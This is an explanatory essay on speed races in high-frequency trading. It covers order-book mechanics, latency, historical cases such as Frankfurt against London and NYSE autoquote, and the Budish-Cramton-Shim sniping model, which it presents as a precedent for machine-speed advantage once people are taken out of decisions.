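# Speed Races in High-Frequency Trading as a Precedent for Machine-Speed Advantage

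## How an electronic exchange handles orders

High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading in which a firm trades on its own account, relies on very fast reactions, and holds each position only briefly. It developed on electronic exchanges. Until the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most financial trades. Markets in shares, futures, currencies and government bonds are now almost entirely electronic. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) credits this change with making trading cheaper overall. By the late 2000s, HFT firms had taken over much of the work of posting prices, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026). In January 2010, the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said in its *Concept release on equity market structure*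 that estimates of HFT's share of US stock trading varied widely but were typically half or more.

These firms compete to get their orders to the exchange first. Around 2010 they commonly measured their leads in milliseconds (thousandths of a second), and a decade later in microseconds (millionths) and even nanoseconds (billionths). Such a small lead can be valuable because of how an exchange handles orders when they arrive.

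### The order book

An order states a direction (buy or sell), a quantity and a price, and the exchange adds the time of arrival. The exchange keeps a list of orders that have not yet traded, called the limit order book, and ranks them by price and then by time. More than half of the world's financial markets work this way, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). Traders call an order that finds a match on arrival a market order, and one that finds none and joins the list a limit order. These names only describe what happens to an order, so a single order can be both, as the small book below shows. The example is adapted from the same survey, with quantities converted to shares.

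| Shares wanted | Buying price | Selling price | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $1.50 | $1.53 | 300 |
| 100 | $1.49 | $1.54 | 200 |
| 200 | $1.48 | $1.55 | 100 |

The highest buying price, $1.50, is the bid. The lowest selling price, $1.53, is the ask. The gap between them, three cents here, is the spread.

If a buyer now offers $1.51 for 300 shares, no seller will accept, so the order joins the book as the highest bid and the spread narrows to two cents. If the original book instead receives an order to buy 500 shares at up to $1.55, the order trades at once, taking 300 shares at $1.53 and 200 at $1.54, and the ask rises to $1.55. The buyer pays the prices already in the book, an average of $1.534 a share, rather than the $1.55 limit. If the original book instead receives an order to sell 400 shares at $1.50, 200 go to the buyer already waiting at that price, and the other 200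 stay in the book as the new lowest offer.

When several orders stand at the same price, most order books fill the earliest one first. *Orders and the order book*, an explainer by the market maker Optiver, calls this rule price-time priority. (Some exchanges modify it. Nasdaq, for instance, lets traders hide orders, and fills all the visible orders at a price before any hidden one.) Suppose the 300 shares at $1.53 come from two sellers, firm A with 200 and firm B with 100, and B's order arrived four microseconds after A's. If the next buyer wants 200 shares at $1.53, A sells all of them and B sells none. The size of the delay doesn't matter, so B would have done no worse by arriving an hour later, provided nobody else had joined the queue in the meantime. To get ahead of A now, B would have to lower its price by at least one tick, the smallest step between prices that the exchange permits.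 If the tick is a cent, that costs B a cent a share, whereas arriving before A would have put it first in the queue at $1.53.

The same rule applies to orders that take shares out of the book. Suppose firms C and D both want the 300 shares offered at $1.53, and neither will pay more. C's order reaches the exchange seven microseconds before D's, so the exchange matches C with the two sellers and C buys all 300 shares. When D's order arrives, the lowest offer is $1.54, and D gets nothing. A seven-microsecond gap is realistic. In 2015 data from the London Stock Exchange, Aquilina and colleagues found that the winner of such a race most often beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds.

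The rule applies no matter how small the lead is. An exchange of this kind handles the orders for a given share one at a time, so even if a million messages about that share arrived at the same instant, its computer would still process one of them first.

### What a market maker does

Buyers and sellers seldom arrive at the same moment. A market maker lets them trade without waiting for each other by posting standing offers to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. In the book above, a market maker who buys at $1.50 and sells at $1.53 makes three cents a share, if both offers trade and the price doesn't move in between. Investors pay for the ability to trade immediately. Buying at $1.53 costs them half the spread, or 1.5 cents a share more than the $1.515 midpoint between bid and ask.

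Three cents on a share worth $1.50 would be a very wide spread in practice. In *Low-latency trading*, Hasbrouck and Saar (2013) studied 351 large Nasdaq-listed companies in October 2007 and found a median spread of 2.5 cents and a median share price of about $29, which puts the spread at less than 0.1% of the price. A market maker with such thin margins depends on high volume, and a few bad trades can wipe out the profit from many good ones.

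A market maker can lose money by accumulating shares it cannot sell, by trading with people who know something it does not, or by reacting too slowly. A standing offer gives everyone else in the market the right to trade at that price until its owner withdraws it, so economists have compared it to a derivative contract. When news changes the value of a share, the old offer becomes a stale quote, and its owner has to cancel it before another trader accepts it. Traders call taking a stale quote sniping, or latency arbitrage.

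A trader can cancel an order at any time before it executes, but the cancellation waits in the same queue as everyone else's orders. A market maker therefore needs speed to cancel outdated quotes before others trade against them, even if it never snipes anyone itself.

This produces heavy traffic. For the median company in the 2007 sample, traders sent about 26,900 limit orders a day to Nasdaq and cancelled about 24,000, while only about 2,500 incoming orders a day produced a trade. The SEC described market-making firms that cancel 90% or more of their orders, often within a second of sending them. It also noted that the specialists who once did this work on the trading floor had privileges of time and place and owed the market certain duties in return, while the new firms generally have neither the privileges nor the duties.

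### One reaction, stage by stage

Latency is the delay between an event and a trader's response reaching the exchange. Some writers, such as Hasbrouck and Saar, also include the time the exchange then takes to act on the response. The narrower definition has the advantage of covering only the delay that a trader can influence.

When the price of a stock-index future jumps in Chicago, a firm that wants to respond on an exchange in another city must first wait for the signal to arrive. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a signal needs at least 3.3 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres, whatever equipment the firm buys. This delay almost disappears if the event happens on the exchange where the firm means to trade.

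An exchange broadcasts changes in its order book as small packets. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (Maciejewski, 2026) examines more than a year of these packets from the Chicago exchange operator CME. The exchange's matching computer often finished consecutive transactions a fraction of a microsecond apart, but the machine that publishes the results sent at most one packet about every 7.5 microseconds. A burst of trading therefore reaches everyone outside the exchange as a series of evenly spaced packets, and a firm that takes longer than 7.5 microseconds to process each one falls further behind with every packet. Maciejewski's receiver, in its faster configuration, updated its copy of the book in about one microsecond.

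Next the firm's program picks a response, which can take almost no time if the response is simple. In a laboratory test by the benchmarking organisation STAC, a specialised AMD chip took as little as 13.9 nanoseconds from the last bit of incoming data to the first bit of the outgoing order (STAC, 2024). Light travels about four metres in that time. The test used simulated orders and timed how fast data can get in and out of the machine, so a strategy that needs real calculation would be slower.

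The order then travels to the exchange. To shorten this trip, firms use colocation, which means renting space for their computers inside the exchange's data centre, a short cable away from the computer that matches orders. At these speeds even the length of the cable matters, so Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt exchange, gives its colocated customers cables of equal length. It also monitors the network with clocks that agree to within a few nanoseconds.

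A message enters the exchange through one of several gateways, computers that check its format and run risk checks. A sequencer merges the streams from all the gateways into a single queue. The matching engine takes messages from the queue in order, trades them or adds them to the book, and sends out the results. In London in 2015, the median time from a message's arrival to the exchange's reply was about 150 microseconds. Traders control none of this, so Aquilina and colleagues define the winner of a race as the first message to reach the outer boundary of the exchange's system. Because gateways vary slightly in how long they take, the message that reached the boundary second got to the matching engine first in about 4% of races.

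People react much more slowly than these machines. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 adults press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. Their average reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correcting for equipment delays. The task was about as easy as possible, with nothing to read or choose. The machine figures in the table come from different exchanges and years, and measure slightly different things. The Frankfurt figure is from Digital AI Finance's *Latency & Performance*, which takes it from slides the exchange issued in March 2025.

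| Interval | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A person presses a button on seeing a shape | 213 milliseconds | Woods and colleagues |
| The fastest traders respond on Nasdaq, 2007–08 | 2–3 milliseconds | Hasbrouck and Saar |
| The fastest response to an update in London, 2015 | 29 microseconds | Aquilina and colleagues |
| The fastest response to an update in Frankfurt, 2025 slides | 2.8 microseconds | Digital AI Finance |
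| A chip turns data into an order in a laboratory | 13.9 nanoseconds | STAC |

If a microsecond lasted a second, the fastest London firm would take half a minute to respond, and a person would take two and a half days to press a button.

### Where a person can stand

Regulators have struggled to define HFT precisely. In 2010 the SEC declined to settle on a definition and instead listed traits, including very fast programs, colocation, short holding periods, many quickly cancelled orders, and ending the day with almost no open positions. European law is more definite. Its definition of a *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reproduces in its handbook, requires equipment meant to minimise latency, a high rate of messages, and a system that determines orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders".

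That last condition concerns the decision loop, the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if each action waits for that person's approval, which is too slow for trading in microseconds. In London in 2015, an exchange could answer a message and the fastest firm could respond in about 180 microseconds in total. More than a thousand such rounds would fit into the time a person needs to press a button, even without reading what they were approving.

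A person can also watch the system and stop it. Orders then go out without waiting for approval, but the longer the person takes to stop the system, the more bad trades go through.

A person can instead set limits in advance, for example on the size of an order or the total a program may lose, and leave the machine to apply them. This applies human judgement to every order at machine speed, but only to problems that somebody foresaw. Regulators call such checks on outgoing orders pre-trade controls. ESMA (2026), the European Union's markets regulator, covered them among other subjects in guidance it issued to national supervisors in February 2026. A firm can also set limits and have someone monitor the program.

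Legal categories do not match these distinctions neatly. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) reports that, under the same guidance, trading still counts as algorithmic when a human intervenes, provided a program sets even one parameter of the order for a purpose other than routing or post-trade processing. A trader who approves every order may therefore be doing algorithmic trading, though not HFT. Whether a person is in the loop also depends on what counts as the action. Pension funds and other large investors use programs that break a big purchase into small orders and send them to the market over time. The portfolio manager chooses the share and the amount, and the program chooses only how to carry out the purchase, so the person is in the loop for the investment but out of it for each order.

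HFT firms were early to stop having people approve individual orders. They did so for commercial reasons, and there is now a lot of data on what followed. Other kinds of work may be moving the same way. Aldridge describes software agents, built on language models, that search for goods, negotiate over them and pay for them with little or no human involvement, and treats them as the next wave of market automation after HFT. What does the trading industry show about small speed advantages gained by taking people out of decisions?

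## Replacing people and outrunning other machines are different gains

Trading firms have profited from speed in two ways. Exchanges and firms first replaced people with machines, which saved wages and shortened the time that outdated prices stayed on display. Once programs posted most of the prices, firms began paying to make their programs faster than their rivals'. Replacing a person saves about 200 milliseconds on even the simplest decision, which is at least 20,000 times the usual winning margin in the London races of 2015.

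The two gains also differ in that only the gain from replacing people lasts once rivals catch up. If every market maker replaces its staff with equally fast programs, each firm still saves the wages and corrects its prices sooner than a person could. Replacing people can therefore benefit a whole market at once, including the investors who trade in it. But if one firm pays to respond ten microseconds sooner than the others, and the others then pay to match it, the lead disappears and every firm has higher costs than before.

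### How Frankfurt's screens beat London's floor

In open outcry, people on a trading floor agreed trades by shouting and signalling to one another. The best-documented case of open outcry losing to electronic trading concerned Bund futures, which are contracts to buy or sell ten-year German government bonds on a set later date. The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) launched floor trading in its Bund contract in 1988. Seventeen German banks founded the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB) in Frankfurt as an electronic exchange in January 1990, and it listed a nearly identical contract that November. The table draws on two histories of the contest, *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (Pirrong, 2005) and *Competition between Exchanges* (Cantillon and Yin, 2010).

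| Date | DTB's share of Bund futures trading | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 1991 | Almost 20% | German banks agreed to act as market makers on DTB |
| 1993 | 24% | Most of this business came from German banks |
| Start of 1997 | About 35% | DTB had offered screens in London since March 1996 |
| January 1998 | More than 50% | DTB cut its fees |
| July 1998 | More than 95% | LIFFE had cut its own fees in late March |
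| October 1998 | More than 99.9% | Trading in London had all but ended |

The Independent reported in the contest's last months that investors judged the German system "cheaper and quicker". That system handled orders in fewer steps. In London, the broker who spoke to the client passed the order to a second broker on the floor, and clerks routed the deal back to the office. In Frankfurt, one broker could talk to the client and type in the order. But a person still chose the price, and neither history describes traders winning business by being a fraction of a second faster than their rivals.

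Quicker handling didn't produce better prices either. Pirrong found that spreads were slightly narrower in London than in Frankfurt until about May 1998, by which time LIFFE had lost some four-fifths of the trade. Breedon and Holland (1998), in *Electronic versus open outcry markets*, found that the variable costs of trading were similar in the two places. At similar daily volumes, though, a trade of a given size moved the price less on London's floor than on Frankfurt's screens. Pirrong attributes this to screens hiding who is trading, which lets a well-informed trader cause bigger losses for the people on the other side.

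There is more evidence for cost. In 1997 DTB charged about 33 cents a contract, half LIFFE's fee. In January 1998 it capped each trader's annual fees, so medium and large traders paid no fee for an extra trade. DTB gained 17 percentage points of market share that month, its largest monthly gain, and LIFFE did not respond until 27 March. Firms also saved on staff and equipment. Pirrong cites a Price Waterhouse estimate that executing a contract cost about three times as much on a floor as on a screen.

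The fee cut would not have been enough a few months earlier. By Pirrong's estimates, which probably overstate the differences, a 100-contract trade in October 1997 still cost about $4 a contract less in London once its effect on the price was included. Trading on DTB then deepened, and by January the heaviest traders paid about 50 cents a contract less in Frankfurt. As traders moved, others had more reason to follow, because traders prefer to trade where others do. Pirrong concludes that a cost difference of around 3% was enough to move the whole market.

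DTB could get that close because the German banks had supported it for years, and perhaps because traders abroad could now reach it. Cantillon and Yin modelled which firms joined each exchange and found that deregulated access from abroad had only a marginal effect on DTB's membership, smaller than waiving its admission fee would have had. But Pirrong reports that just ten American firms with DTB terminals accounted for 18% of its Bund volume by October 1997. Both findings can be true, since a few members can bring a lot of business. Access probably helped DTB build volume, while lower costs decided when the market moved. There is little sign that speed mattered except as part of cheaper handling.

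LIFFE was slow to respond partly because its members owned it, many of whom were independent floor traders whose livelihoods depended on the pit, as The Independent pointed out. It kept its short-term interest rate futures in the pit for a while, and a spokesperson told the same newspaper that these more complex contracts suited open outcry. In November 1999 LIFFE moved them to screens too. FX Markets' *Liffe Announces Breakneck Switch To Electronic Trading* reported that the switch had come sooner than floor traders expected.

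### When programs began setting the prices

The Frankfurt screens replaced floor brokers and clerks, but people still set the prices. A change at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) in 2003 shows more clearly what happened when programs took over more of that work. Until then, a dealer called a specialist oversaw the trading in each stock, and clerks, who could barely keep up, typed in changes to the best bid and ask. If a new or cancelled electronic order changed the best price and nobody updated the display, software did so only after 30 seconds.

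The exchange then introduced "autoquote", which published each such change automatically. It began with six large stocks on 29 January 2003, added more than 200 over the next two months, and added the rest on 27 May. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008; final version 2011) used these staggered dates in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* to test whether trading by program lowers costs. Share prices were rising and markets were calming in early 2003, so a before-and-after comparison would have been misleading. The staggered dates let them compare stocks with and without autoquote on the same day.

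Their data covered 1,082 stocks over eight months. They couldn't see which orders came from programs, so they estimated program activity from the number of electronic messages relative to the value of trading. In the most active fifth of stocks, message traffic rose by about 50% as autoquote was introduced, an increase that is hard to attribute to human traders.

For the largest stocks, half the displayed spread narrowed by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with an average half-spread of 5.31 from 2001 to 2005. The half-spread that investors actually paid fell by 0.17 basis points, compared with an average of 3.67. The main tests found no reliable effect in smaller stocks, most of which switched on the same final day, leaving few others to compare them with.

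After autoquote, revenue rose for traders who posted prices, even though spreads shrank and Hendershott and colleagues had expected competition from programs to cut it. Suppose an investor buys at three basis points above the midpoint, and the midpoint rises by two over the next five minutes. The seller has earned only one basis point, because the shares are now worth more. After autoquote, these later price moves shrank by more than the spread did, so traders who posted prices kept more of the spread. The likely reason is that programs withdrew or changed outdated offers before anyone traded on them.

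Investors and the programs' owners thus shared the gain. Hendershott and colleagues suggest that good programs took time to build, so the few firms that had them faced little competition at first. The specialists' share of trading in the largest stocks fell, which suggests that the extra revenue went to other firms. An early adopter can profit from a lead over people and firms that still rely on them, but that profit should shrink as others automate, even if nobody builds a faster machine.

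### One fast firm in Dutch shares

In *High frequency trading and the new market makers*, Menkveld (2013) followed one high-frequency firm as it entered the market for Dutch shares, which traded mainly on Euronext, an exchange that was already electronic. A rival exchange, Chi-X, opened in April 2007 with low fees and a fast system, but for some months it attracted only 1–2% of trades. Its share jumped above 10% in August, when the firm began trading on both exchanges.

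The data identified trading firms only by codes, and each firm had a different code on each exchange. Menkveld (2010), the working-paper version, explains how the firm could still be identified. The holdings under one code on Chi-X and one on Euronext mirrored each other, so their sum repeatedly returned to zero, as it would if a single firm were buying on one exchange and selling on the other.

Over 200 trading days, the firm averaged 1,397 trades per stock per day. It took part in 64.4% of Chi-X's trades and 8.1% of Euronext's. In about four-fifths of its trades, someone else accepted a price it had posted, as expected of a market maker. On average, it could cancel and replace an order in at most 1.67 milliseconds. After exchange and clearing fees, it earned €1.55 per trade from the spread and lost €0.68 as prices moved against its holdings, leaving a profit of about €0.88 before fixed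 costs such as software and equipment.

Spreads in Dutch shares fell by about half around the firm's arrival, measured against Belgian shares, which also traded on Euronext but did not come to Chi-X until April 2008. A companion study by Jovanovic and Menkveld, *Middlemen in Limit Order Markets*, puts the fall at 29% and also finds a 13% drop in trading volume. The firm was not the only reason spreads narrowed. Chi-X was a new exchange with lower charges, and clearing fees fell by 50–60% in the first year. Spreads also stayed low on 24 and 31 December, when the firm was almost absent, which Menkveld takes as a sign that others had followed its example.

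The case mixes the two gains. A machine is far better than a person at checking two exchanges at once and adjusting prices on both, and any firm with the right software could do this. But the firm also made €0.45 per trade from price movements on positions it held for less than five seconds, while it lost money on most longer ones. That short-term profit may have come from reacting sooner than other traders, but the averages can't show how much of it did.

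### Most of the savings came early

Trading costs seem not to have kept falling steeply as machines got faster, which suggests that outrunning other machines helped investors less than replacing people did. Aquilina and colleagues reviewed the evidence and place most of the decline between the mid-to-late 1990s and the early-to-mid 2000s. Much of the race from milliseconds to microseconds came later.

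Other changes in the same years could also have narrowed spreads. In early 2001 American exchanges cut the smallest permitted price step to one cent, which allowed spreads to shrink regardless of who was posting prices. One cent also became the minimum displayed spread. Hendershott and colleagues found that the fall in NYSE spreads levelled off towards the end of 2005 as more stocks reached that minimum, and extra speed could not have narrowed those spreads further. *Electronic trading and market structure*, a review paper for the British government, attributes the lower costs of the electronic era mainly to competition, with computers' ability to avoid bad trades as a possible second cause. Such competition requires several firms with good programs, but they need not differ in speed.

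### Where people went on deciding

Autoquote was a by-product of an attempt to win back large trades. The NYSE had been losing these "block trades" to the upstairs market, where brokers look for someone to take the other side of a big order and agree a price privately. The exchange wanted to display a firm price for large quantities, typically at least 15,000 shares, and introduced autoquote to give specialists and clerks time to manage this large-order quote. The large-order quote went live in June 2003, but only a handful of big orders ever used it, mainly because traders could negotiate much better prices upstairs. The exchange dropped it in July 2005 but kept autoquote.

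A standing offer for 15,000 shares needs a wide spread, because the trader who accepts it may know that the price is about to move. A broker upstairs can choose whom to approach and how much to reveal, and can judge why the other side wants to trade. Arriving a few microseconds sooner doesn't help with any of this. The London floor seems to have had a similar advantage, since Breedon and Holland found that trades there were larger than on DTB's screens.

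Dealer markets also continued to allow negotiation. A buyer contacts one or more dealers and bargains with them, and there is no central queue that gives priority to the first to arrive. Aldridge describes electronic requests for quotes as a modern version of this practice, so the parties may use machines to send messages while still searching and negotiating.

However, less trading is now left to people. Investors increasingly used programs to split their orders instead of looking for a single counterparty, and autoquote reduced the average trade size in the largest stocks. After autoquote arrived, NYSE specialists still executed most trades by hand, and the exchange kept about 80% of trading in its listed stocks. By 2010, according to Menkveld, the exchange's share had fallen to 25%, and much of the lost trading had moved to newer electronic markets.

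### Can a market maker have one gain without the other?

A market maker might reject this distinction, since the snipers it must outrun also use fast programs. On this view, a machine slower than other machines is hardly better than a person. The NYSE results give this view some support, since much of the benefit there seems to have come from programs correcting prices before others could trade on them.

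Speed can also undo that benefit. Jovanovic and Menkveld point out that a fast trader can use news to update its own prices, which makes offering a trade safer for it, or to trade against other people's outdated prices, which makes offering a trade riskier for them. In *Need for Speed?* (2014), Menkveld and Zoican use a model to show how a faster exchange can widen spreads. Market makers' offers become more likely to meet fast speculators and less likely to meet ordinary investors, so market makers charge more.

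The objection is largely right for a single firm, which uses the same computer and cable to replace people and to outrun other machines, and can't divide their cost between the two purposes. The objection is much weaker for the market as a whole. A quote's safety depends on whether its owner can react before the snipers do. If every firm's machines became ten times slower, their messages would arrive in much the same order and quotes would be about as safe as before, but the machines would still be far faster and cheaper than people.

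Slower firms have also survived as suppliers of quotes. In the London races of 2015, firms outside the six that won most of the races posted about 58% of the offers that racing firms took. Aquilina and colleagues model how such firms can break even. Suppose market makers collect $10 from investors for every $10 that a sniper could take from an offer that isn't cancelled, and five equally fast firms each win a fifth of the races. A fast firm that posts the offer collects $10 and loses $8 on average, because it cancels in time only once in five races. The remaining $2 is exactly what it would make on average by sniping another firm's offer, so it has no reason to undercut the price. A slow firm always loses the race, so it collects $10, loses $10 and breaks even. Investors pay the same $10 whoever posts the offer, and all of it goes to the five fast firms, before equipment costs.

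## Why public news creates a race even among equals

In the example of five equally fast firms, the market maker cancelled its outdated offer in time in only one race out of five. It had the same machines as its rivals and saw the news when they did, but it usually lost because four firms were trying to take the offer and only one was trying to withdraw it. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) model this situation and conclude that as long as an exchange handles orders one at a time, public news creates a profit for whoever arrives first, and trading firms will keep spending on speed to get it.

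Finance theory usually explains such profits by private information. In Glosten and Milgrom's 1985 model, a market maker charges a spread because some of the people it trades with know more than it does. News that everyone receives at once should be reflected in prices without anyone profiting from it. The efficient markets hypothesis, as Eugene Fama set it out in 1970, implies the same. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, presents the speed race as a violation of that hypothesis.

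### One price jump

Budish and colleagues chose assumptions as favourable to cheap trading as they could. Everyone sees a public signal that equals the share's true value, and a trading firm can always sell its shares at that value without cost. Investors arrive at random times and buy or sell for reasons of their own. Nobody has private information, so market makers don't risk trading against someone better informed, and one would expect them to compete until the spread reached zero.

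Sniping prevents this. Suppose a share is worth 100p and six trading firms follow it. One of them acts as market maker, bidding 99p and offering 1,000 shares at 101p, so half the spread is 1p. Public news then raises the value to 103p. The market maker sends a message to cancel the 101p offer, and at the same moment each of the other five firms sends an order to buy 1,000 shares at 101p. The six messages reach the exchange almost together, but its computer processes them one at a time. Because the firms are equally fast, each message has a one-in-six chance of being first.

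If the cancellation comes first, nobody gains or loses. If one of the buying orders comes first, its sender pays 101p for shares worth 103p, and the market maker loses 2p a share, or £20 in total. If the news is bad and the value drops to 97p, the snipers try to sell to the market maker at 99p. The market maker loses five races in six. With *N* firms, it loses (*N* − 1)/*N* of them, which is half against one rival and 99% against 99 rivals.

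### What the market maker has to charge

The market maker recovers its losses from investors through the spread. Budish and colleagues work out how wide the spread must be by comparing two jobs that any of the six firms could do, posting offers and sniping them. The spread settles where both jobs pay the same. If posting paid better, a sniper would undercut the market maker and take over its job. If sniping paid better, the market maker would stop posting at that price and join the snipers.

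Let *I* be the number of investors who arrive in an hour, *K* the number of price jumps in an hour, *J* the size of a jump and *h* the half-spread. Each investor pays the market maker *h* a share, and each successful snipe costs it *J* − *h* a share. For every share on offer, the hourly earnings are:

- Market maker: *I* × *h* − (*N* − 1)/*N* × *K* × (*J* − *h*)
- Each sniper: 1/*N* × *K* × (*J* − *h*)

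When these are equal, *N* drops out, leaving the first equilibrium condition:

*I* × *h* = *K* × (*J* − *h*)

The left side is what investors pay. The right side is everything that sniping puts at stake, which is the prize in the race. (If jumps vary in size, only those larger than *h* are worth sniping, so *K* counts only these and *J* − *h* becomes their average excess over the half-spread.)

Suppose investors arrive 120 times an hour and trade 1,000 shares each, and the price jumps by 3p 60 times an hour. Then the half-spread, *h*, satisfies 120 × *h* = 60 × (3 − *h*), so it is 1p. Investors pay 120 × 1,000 × 1p, or £1,200 an hour, which equals the hourly prize of 60 × 1,000 × 2p.

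No other half-spread would last. At 1.5p, with six firms, the market maker would earn £1,050 an hour and each sniper only £150, so the snipers would undercut it. At 0.5p, the market maker would lose £650 an hour while each sniper made £250, so no firm would want to post offers.

Large orders cost even more per share, because a sniper takes everything on offer at a stale price but only some investors want to trade a large amount. Suppose 30 of the 120 investors want 2,000 shares instead of 1,000. A second block of 1,000 shares then earns its half-spread only 30 times an hour but can still lose money on all 60 jumps. It breaks even at a half-spread of 2p, twice that of the first block. Budish and colleagues therefore expect sniping to make order books thinner as well as more expensive to trade on. The rest of the example uses only the first block.

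### Where the £1,200 goes

With six firms, the market maker collects £1,200 an hour, loses £1,000 of it to snipers and keeps £200. Each of the five snipers also makes £200. Suppose each firm spends £200 an hour on equipment, data lines and staff to be as fast as the others. All six then break even. If only five firms raced, each would take £240, and a sixth could join without losing money. If a seventh joined, each firm's share would fall to £171 and all seven would lose money.

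This gives the second equilibrium condition, in which *c* is the hourly cost of speed for one firm:

*N* × *c* = *K* × (*J* − *h*) = *I* × *h*

The firms together spend the whole prize on speed, and the money comes from investors. Budish wrote in his 2023 restatement that the prize, the spending and the cost to investors are the same sum.

Neither condition includes a firm's reaction time. If all six firms' machines responded in ten microseconds instead of ten milliseconds, each firm would still win one race in six, the half-spread would still be 1p and the prize would still be £1,200. The same would be true if six equally quick people were pressing buttons. The table shows what happens when other parts of the example change.

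| Change to the example | Half-spread | Prize per hour | Firms that can cover their costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1p | £1,200 | 6 |
| Every firm becomes 1,000 times faster at the same cost | 1p | £1,200 | 6 |
| Speed costs £300 an hour instead of £200 | 1p | £1,200 | 4 |
| Prices jump twice as often | 1.5p | £1,800 | 9 |
| Each jump is twice as large | 2p | £2,400 | 12 |
| Investors arrive twice as often | 0.6p | £1,440 | 7 |

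More expensive equipment reduces the number of firms but not their total spending. When investors trade more often, the cost of sniping is divided among more trades, which narrows the spread. The prize still grows, because sniping is more profitable when the spread is narrower.

The model leaves out one benefit of general speed. Faster machines shorten the time an offer stays stale, so an ordinary investor is less likely to trade at the wrong price by chance. That benefit was probably substantial when programs replaced clerks at the New York Stock Exchange. It must be very small when delays fall from ten milliseconds to ten microseconds, because companies publish quarterly earnings only about once every eight billion milliseconds, as Budish notes.

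The model is also consistent with the fall in trading costs that came with automation. In an earlier version of the paper, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) say that spreads are wider than they need to be, which can be true even if spreads are narrower than they were in the days of the trading floor.

### A future in Chicago and a fund in New York

For evidence, Budish and colleagues compared a futures contract that trades in Chicago with a fund whose shares trade in New York. Both track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their prices move together almost perfectly over a day, an hour or even a minute, but not over a few milliseconds, because each has its own order book and somebody has to carry a price change from one to the other. In 2011 the median correlation between their returns was about 0.09 over ten milliseconds and 0.007 over one. Light needs about four milliseconds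 to travel between the two cities, but the one-millisecond correlation was still close to zero after allowing for this delay.

These short gaps are profitable. On 9 August 2011, a little after 1:51 pm in Chicago, the future's price jumped by about 2.5 index points while the fund's price did not move. Anyone who bought the fund and sold the future then was nearly certain to profit once the fund caught up. In the 2013 version, Budish and colleagues counted about a thousand such opportunities a day and valued the trade at about $75 million a year, or roughly $300 an opportunity.

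Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, while the median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. Competition raised the speed that a firm needed but did not shrink profits, as it would in an ordinary arbitrage. The number of opportunities varied a lot, almost entirely with market volatility, much as the prize in the worked example depends on how often prices jump.

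This is good evidence that faster firms do not compete the prize away. It is weaker evidence that they spend all of it, because Budish and colleagues calculated the $75 million from prices and had no records of what firms spent to earn it. It also covers only one pair of investments. Budish lists many similar pairs, in government bonds, currencies, metals and coffee. He also lists races across exchanges that trade the same fund, races to respond to announcements, and races for first place in the queue at a given price. Budish and colleagues extrapolated from the S&P 500 trade to a yearly total in the billions of dollars, but were reluctant to give a precise figure. Researchers later measured such races directly, using exchange messages from losers as well as winners.

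### When speed also helps firms find a trade

In the sniping model, speed is useful only for winning races. In *Equilibrium Fast Trading*, Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2015) consider a second use. The same share often trades on several exchanges, and a fast connection helps an institution find a good price before it disappears. But the institution also sees market news before slower traders do. Whoever takes the other side of a trade has to allow for this, so prices get worse for everyone. Biais and colleagues conclude that institutions overinvest in speed because each one counts its own gain and ignores the harm to the rest.

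The working version, Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2011), *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, gives a numerical example. Suppose news is about to raise or lower a share's value by £1. Each institution also has its own reason to buy or sell, such as hedging or tax, which makes the trade worth 90p to it. Slow institutions find someone to trade with nine times in ten. Fast institutions always find someone, and they know the news. The dealers on the other side don't know the news and set prices at which they expect to break even.

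If every institution is slow, dealers can't infer the news from orders, trades take place at a fair price, and each institution gains 81p on average (nine-tenths of 90p). If one becomes fast, it can trade in the direction of the news at that fair price, gaining £1 on average. If all become fast, dealers assume that anyone buying has good news, and they charge the full £1 for it. An institution then trades only when the news agrees with its own reason for trading, which happens half the time, and its average gain drops to 45p. An institution that stayed slow would face the same £1 charge on a trade worth only 90p to it, so it would stop trading and gain nothing.

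So even if speed were free, each institution would be 36p worse off when all were fast than when all were slow. This result depends on how often slow institutions find a trading partner. If they find one only three times in ten, each gains 27p when all are slow, and they are better off when all are fast, before counting the cost of the technology. Even then, too many may buy it. In one example with this lower success rate, every institution pays for speed, although their combined gains after costs would be highest if only 56% did.

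In the 2015 version of their paper, Biais and colleagues find that a single market with a tax on investment in speed does best. They do not recommend a ban, which they find does worse than offering traders a choice between a market with fast traders and one without.

*Trading Speed Competition*, another model of the same problem, is more favourable to speed. In it, market makers and the traders who accept their offers both pay to watch the market more closely, and each side's investment makes the other side's trades more likely to succeed. If every additional trade is worth as much as the last, this shared benefit mostly outweighs the waste of the race. Whether firms overinvest therefore depends on how many useful trades their speed makes possible. Speed in a sniping race probably adds very few, because if the winner had not competed, the runner-up would have taken the same stale offer a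 few microseconds later, or the market maker would have cancelled it.

### Without free entry, equal speeds or purely public news

Real trading firms can't enter the race as easily as the model supposes. If only three firms had the necessary skills, the half-spread would still be 1p, because *N* does not affect it, and investors would still pay £1,200 an hour. But each firm would collect £400 and spend £200. Half the prize would then be profit, unless the three used it to outbid one another for even faster equipment. Free entry therefore matters for who ends up with the money, and much less for what investors pay. (There must be at least two firms, since a single one would have nobody to snipe it and nobody to undercut it.)

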